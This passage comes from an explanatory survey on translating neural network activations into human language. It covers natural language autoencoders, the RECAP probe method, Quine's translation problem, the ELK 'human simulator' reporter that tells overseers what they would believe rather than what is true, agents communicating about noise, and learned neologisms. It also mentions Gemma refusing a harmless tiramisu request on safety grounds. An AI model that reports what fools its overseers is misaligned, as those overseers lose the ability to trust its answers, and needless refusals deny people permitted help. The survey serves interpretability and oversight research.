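| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, usual | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and was about as informative overall. But most of its claims still lacked support, and the improvement came mainly from preventing the usual deterioration during training. The relabelling proof also applies to Flow-NLA, because if the new reconstructor undoes a swap of words before removing the noise, its errors and the reward stay the same.

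### Rewarding true claims and widening the input

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the source text and several possible continuations, then rate the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. They made this score part of the verbalizer's reward.

When the researchers applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, one text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one referred to an academic event at a "likely university setting". The researchers therefore applied the reward for only 50 steps, after the usual 500. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions became only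 slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

This reward can break the symmetry in Denamganaï's proof, because it compares the words with something outside the NLA. But Opus can only check claims about the text, so claims about the model's intentions don't affect the reward. Nobody has shown that making claims about the text more accurate improves the accuracy of claims about intentions too.

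Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more input. One version received activations from 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at finding secret words that were easier to read in early layers. Another added a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions, which improved its estimates of when a book was written. A verbalizer with both changes and the brief accuracy reward did better than the original design on most tests. A separate version can read the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so covering a long transcript takes less compute. Averaging helped reveal invented results, which affect a whole passage, but obscured secret words, which show up most clearly at a single token.

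### Changing the model instead of the NLA

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction, but the verbalizer only rearranged its sentences to raise the score. His alternative, RECAP, changes how the model under study is trained. During training, small linear predictors must recover chosen facts, such as whether a given word appeared recently, from the model's activations, so the model learns to keep these facts in an easily readable form. An independent probe can then check a verbalizer's claims about these facts.

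In the artificial worlds, new NLAs for models trained this way described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. With 64 chosen words, 44% to 46% of the words an NLA reported were in the text, compared with about 6% for the unmodified model. The change had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text.

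The probe was more reliable than the descriptions. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that lowers the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for a false word. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time, while the probe for the unmodified model did no better than chance.

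RECAP can't help with a model that has already finished training, and the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps if further training omits the predictors. A readable fact may also have no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP also covers only facts selected in advance, and for other words the probe did no better than in the unmodified model.

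## Features that human words do not name

The tests of NLAs relied on facts that can be stated in English, such as a text's topic or a book's period. A network may also use features that have no English name, and a translator limited to existing words will then return a word for something else. Even a feature with a name can be mistranslated if it always occurs with another, like snow and freezing in the weather station example.

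### Texture and colour

Suppose an agent sends one message whenever an object has a textured surface, and never when it is smooth. The translator's list has no word for texture, only "red" and "ok". People say "red" of 90% of red things and 10% of other things, and they say "ok" equally often of everything. Half of all objects are textured, and half are red.

The listener sees nothing, so the belief-matching score is the KL divergence between the belief after the message and the belief after the word. The table gives these beliefs for a world where texture and colour are unrelated, and for one where 95% of textured things are red and 95% of smooth things are not.

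| Object | Unrelated: before | After message | After "red" | Linked: before | After message | After "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured, red | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Textured, not red | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Smooth, red | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Smooth, not red | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.095 |

If texture and colour are unrelated, "red" scores

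0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = 1.20 nats

The empty word leaves the listener's starting belief unchanged and has the best score, ln 2 = 0.69. This is reasonable, because "red" would give the listener a false belief and "ok" would not.

If they are linked, "red" scores

0.95 ln(0.95/0.855) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.005) = 0.22 nats

The empty word still scores 0.69, so the translator now picks "red", which is wrong. More generally, if a share c of textured things are red and the same share of smooth things are not, the score of "red" is

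c ln(1/0.9) + (1 − c) ln(1/0.1)

This falls below 0.69 once c exceeds about 73%, so the link doesn't have to be very strong.

A word for texture that people used equally reliably would score ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 in both worlds, the best score in each. The missing word is therefore the main problem here. But if all textured things and no smooth things were red, "red" would also score 0.11, and more data of the same kind could not break the tie.

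The wrong translation can also pass a test. Suppose a listener has to find the textured object in a pair where the other is smooth, but hears "red". The listener picks the red object, or guesses if the colours match. In the linked world, this listener finds the textured object 95% of the time. When texture and colour are unrelated, the listener is right half the time, no better than chance. If only the smooth object is red, the listener is always wrong. Only objects that are textured but not red, or red but smooth, reveal the error. In a test with 20 textured objects from the linked world, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are red.

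Researchers can make such objects on purpose, but only if they suspect that texture matters. Andreas and colleagues give the translator a description of each state, in a form that someone chose beforehand. If that description records colour but not texture, "red" scores just 0.02 in the linked world and looks like a nearly perfect translation. In the unrelated world, the message would appear to mean nothing.

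### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) concerns features that coincide in every possible observation. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in other situations. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker who meant any of these would give the same answers. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

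The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Someone who means rabbits should say yes and someone who means parts should say no, but only if the linguist has correctly translated the local expression for "the same as". If that expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", both will say yes. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that there is then no fact about which one is right.

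Noam Chomsky replied that every science has this problem, because evidence always fits more than one theory and scientists accept the best one anyway. Quine answered that the problem is worse for translation than for physics, because even a complete account of the physical facts would not determine which translation to choose.

In 1975, Gareth Evans looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they agree only when the whole animal is white, "rabbit" explains their behaviour better. A translator can keep "rabbit part" by translating "white" as "part of a white rabbit", but then the meaning of every adjective has to refer to whole rabbits. Evans thought such a translation no longer explains why people use the words as they do.

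Other replies appeal to something outside the speech. The philosopher David Lewis held that some categories are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what a word means. Psychologists such as Ellen Markman found that young children assume a new word names a whole object, so children and their parents tend to make the same guess. A linguist can expect other people to have this habit, but it is less clear that a network does.

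Quine's example is fairly harmless for someone supervising a network, because a warning about rabbit parts is as useful as a warning about rabbits. Ambiguity causes more trouble when two features agree in every case anyone has checked but differ in a case that matters.

### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind, in which people can't label the cases that matter. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with cameras and machinery. A network receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program then looks for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the network would have to represent the tampering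 somewhere in its activations.

The designers want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses these activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They have people answer the question for simple plans that they fully understand, and train the reporter on the answers. At least two reporters fit this data perfectly:

- The direct translator finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
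- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and answers that.

The honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers on the training examples, so they have the same training error. They disagree when tampering is good enough to fool people. If a few such cases got into the training data, people would label them wrongly, and the human simulator would fit the data better than the honest reporter. English has words for the feature each one reports, so a larger vocabulary would not help.

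Much of the report consists of proposed solutions and counterexamples to them. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results truthfully, but a reporter that simulates a more careful observer would still pass. In another, AI assistants help people understand more complicated plans, but the reporter could then simulate the best-informed person and fail wherever the network has information that person lacks.

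Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact. This works if the network represents the diamond as a single thing. If it represents the world as atoms, finding the diamond among them might take more work than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the activations as random numbers to choose between stories a person would find plausible.

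These counterexamples describe the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can think of one plausible way for it to fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. The argument therefore shows that good answers on cases people understand can't rule out a reporter that simulates people, but not that training will produce one.

NLAs start with a similar weakness, because a verbalizer can match Claude's example summaries at least as well by describing what a reader would infer from the text as by describing what the target model has computed. Reconstruction training only partly corrects this.

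### Agents that succeeded on random noise

In the SmartVault, the network and the people both have some notion of a diamond. But in *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found agents whose messages may not have referred to objects at all.

The researchers repeated an earlier guessing game. A Sender sees two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. One is the target, and the Sender sends one of 100 symbols to indicate which. A Receiver gets the symbol, sees the two photographs in random order, and has to pick the target. In a harder version, the Receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so the agents can't rely on details of one picture. The photographs covered 463 concepts. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a vision network trained to name objects, so information about the objects was readily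 available to them.

After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these numbers with random ones that described no object. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where chance is 50%:

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

They also calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in each agent's space and in the vision network's, then correlated the results. In the easier game, the two agents' similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the vision network's. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the Sender's space. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the Sender's space.

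When the experimenters switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the Sender's most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The agents apparently compared the two inputs and sent something like "the one with more of this", where "this" is a mixture of the 4,096 numbers that has no English name. A translator limited to a list of object names would therefore have no correct option.

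Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts. This seems too strong for the harder game. Agents trained on it were right 83% of the time although they saw different photographs, so their symbols must have depended on something common to photographs of the same kind of thing. Success on noise proves that the code can work without objects, but it may still carry information about objects when they are present. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* adds the caveat that the vision network in such studies is usually fixed.

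According to this 2021 paper, the results describe how the code relates to the vision network's output. They do not show what agents would do if they could also learn to see.

### Chess concepts without names

The agents had no reason to use human concepts, since almost any difference between two inputs was enough to win. Chess gives a network more reason to, because some ways of understanding a position lead to better moves than others. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The Decoder reports that researchers compared its activations with human concepts on about 100,000 human games and found that it had developed counterparts to concepts such as king safety and material advantage. It learned the value of the pieces first and basic opening knowledge soon afterwards.

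The match with human concepts seems to get worse in the deeper layers of some networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Accuracy may instead fall because the later layers are closer to choosing a move and no longer need these concepts in a readable form.

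Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They kept candidates that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They turned each concept into a set of chess puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles and studied solutions, and all four did better when tested again.

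Teaching by example doesn't require a word for the concept, but it doesn't avoid the problem of coinciding features. A player could learn something that works on these puzzles but differs from AlphaZero's concept elsewhere, just as the listener in the texture example does well with "red". Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with four players it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice with puzzles whose solutions are surprising. Chess also makes checking easy because a strong program can evaluate a move, whereas few features in a language model have such a test.

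### New words

Once people can recognise a feature, they can give it a name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should do this routinely. If a network has a feature that resembles sentiment, calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human concept, while a new word reminds them that it may differ.

One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new idea in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that a long description is awkward to reuse and combine, just as it would be awkward to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one. Andreas and colleagues suggested a middle option for future work, in which the translator would compose new phrases from smaller parts instead of choosing from a fixed list.

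Hewitt and colleagues create new words by adding tokens to the model's vocabulary. They use each new token in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjust only its embedding until the model gives the desired kind of answer.

In one experiment, the word stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma, an open model from Google, scored several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma then gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good answer about how to make tiramisu, it refused on safety grounds. People could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores, although nobody had trained the word on its negative.

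A larger study followed later that year. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple features of answers, using 700 questions for each, and then asked the model what the words meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table gives the share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples that each kind of prompt closed:

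| Feature of the answers | New word | Model's description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The model had never seen a description of any of these words, yet its own descriptions worked surprisingly well. The exception was the word for frequent use of "like", whose description missed most of the effect.

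A description can work on the model and still mislead people. In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. One of its suggestions was "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a request for brevity with these models but not with people.

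The check measures only how a text affects a model, so it has the same limitation as the reconstruction score that Denamganaï analysed.

New words have a more basic limit as translations of an unknown code. Training one requires examples that have the feature and examples that don't, so someone must already have found the feature. The seven features in the table all have ordinary English descriptions. The same study includes a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. People have no short name for this property, and giving the weaker model a few examples in the prompt did not reliably produce such answers. The new word lets people ask for them, but people would still have to study the results to learn what the answers have in common.

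### Leaving a gap in the translation

A translator can also indicate that it has no suitable word. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this in their theory of whale translation. Sperm whales find their way by sonar, and English may lack words for some of what they perceive. The imaginary mermaid who defines correct translations would then write "(something about echolocation)". They add that a better translation might exist, since people can sometimes understand words for experiences they have never had. Some people who have been blind from birth, for example, understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do.

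In belief matching, the score of the empty word, "ok", provides a natural cutoff. If no phrase scores better, the translator should report that it found no translation. This rule gives the right result when texture and colour are unrelated but fails when they are linked, because "red" then scores much better than "ok". A stricter cutoff would reject "red" at 0.22 and keep a texture word at 0.11, but nobody knows in advance how well the correct word would score.

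NLAs have no equivalent rule. The verbalizer always writes a full description, even if it has to confabulate some details. Training would have to reward a system for writing "something about the user that I can't name", but such a phrase would do little to help the reconstructor.

### Do different minds settle on the same concepts?

These remedies would matter less if networks mostly used concepts that people already have. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds in the same world tend to settle on similar concepts because the world makes some concepts more useful than others. This hypothesis resembles the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it is about concepts and covers people as well as networks.

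Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A word has far too many possible meanings for this to work unless babies have narrowed them down before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge Quine's problem, that models with the same predictions can have different internal structures, and prove that translation is still possible under a certain condition.

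Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Each variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Alice's variable is a natural latent if one can also work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature is an example. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, either part reveals it, and it is the only thing they have in common.

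If A is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, whatever variable Bob uses. The reason is short. Since either part reveals A, there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Once B is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So A has a single value for each value of B.

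The converse also holds. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, because each accounts for everything the two parts share. For Alice's guarantee to cover these choices, her variable must be recoverable from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of both results for variables that meet the conditions only approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare.

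In the texture example, suppose that you can tell an object's texture from either half of it. Anyone whose concepts fully explain what the two halves have in common must have information about texture, even without a word for it. This helps with teaching by example and introducing new words, because the learner already has the distinction that the word should name. But the theorem doesn't provide the function that connects the two sides, so someone still has to find it.

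The theorem applies only where both sides make the same predictions. A network that outplays every grandmaster, or predicts the effect of tampering that people don't understand, is useful or dangerous because its predictions differ from people's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue against the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. They expect the gap between model and human concepts to widen as models surpass people, and note that models still react to small prompt changes that mean nothing to people.

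The experiments fit a limited version of the hypothesis. AlphaZero learned the concept of king safety without human help. Vision and language models group items in broadly similar ways, but they match less well on fine distinctions. Agents in a guessing game that rewards any distinction can communicate about noise. Training a language model to predict human text favours human concepts more than the training of AlphaZero or the guessing agents did. English should therefore cover much of what the model's activations encode, with gaps mostly in details and in whatever the model does better than people.
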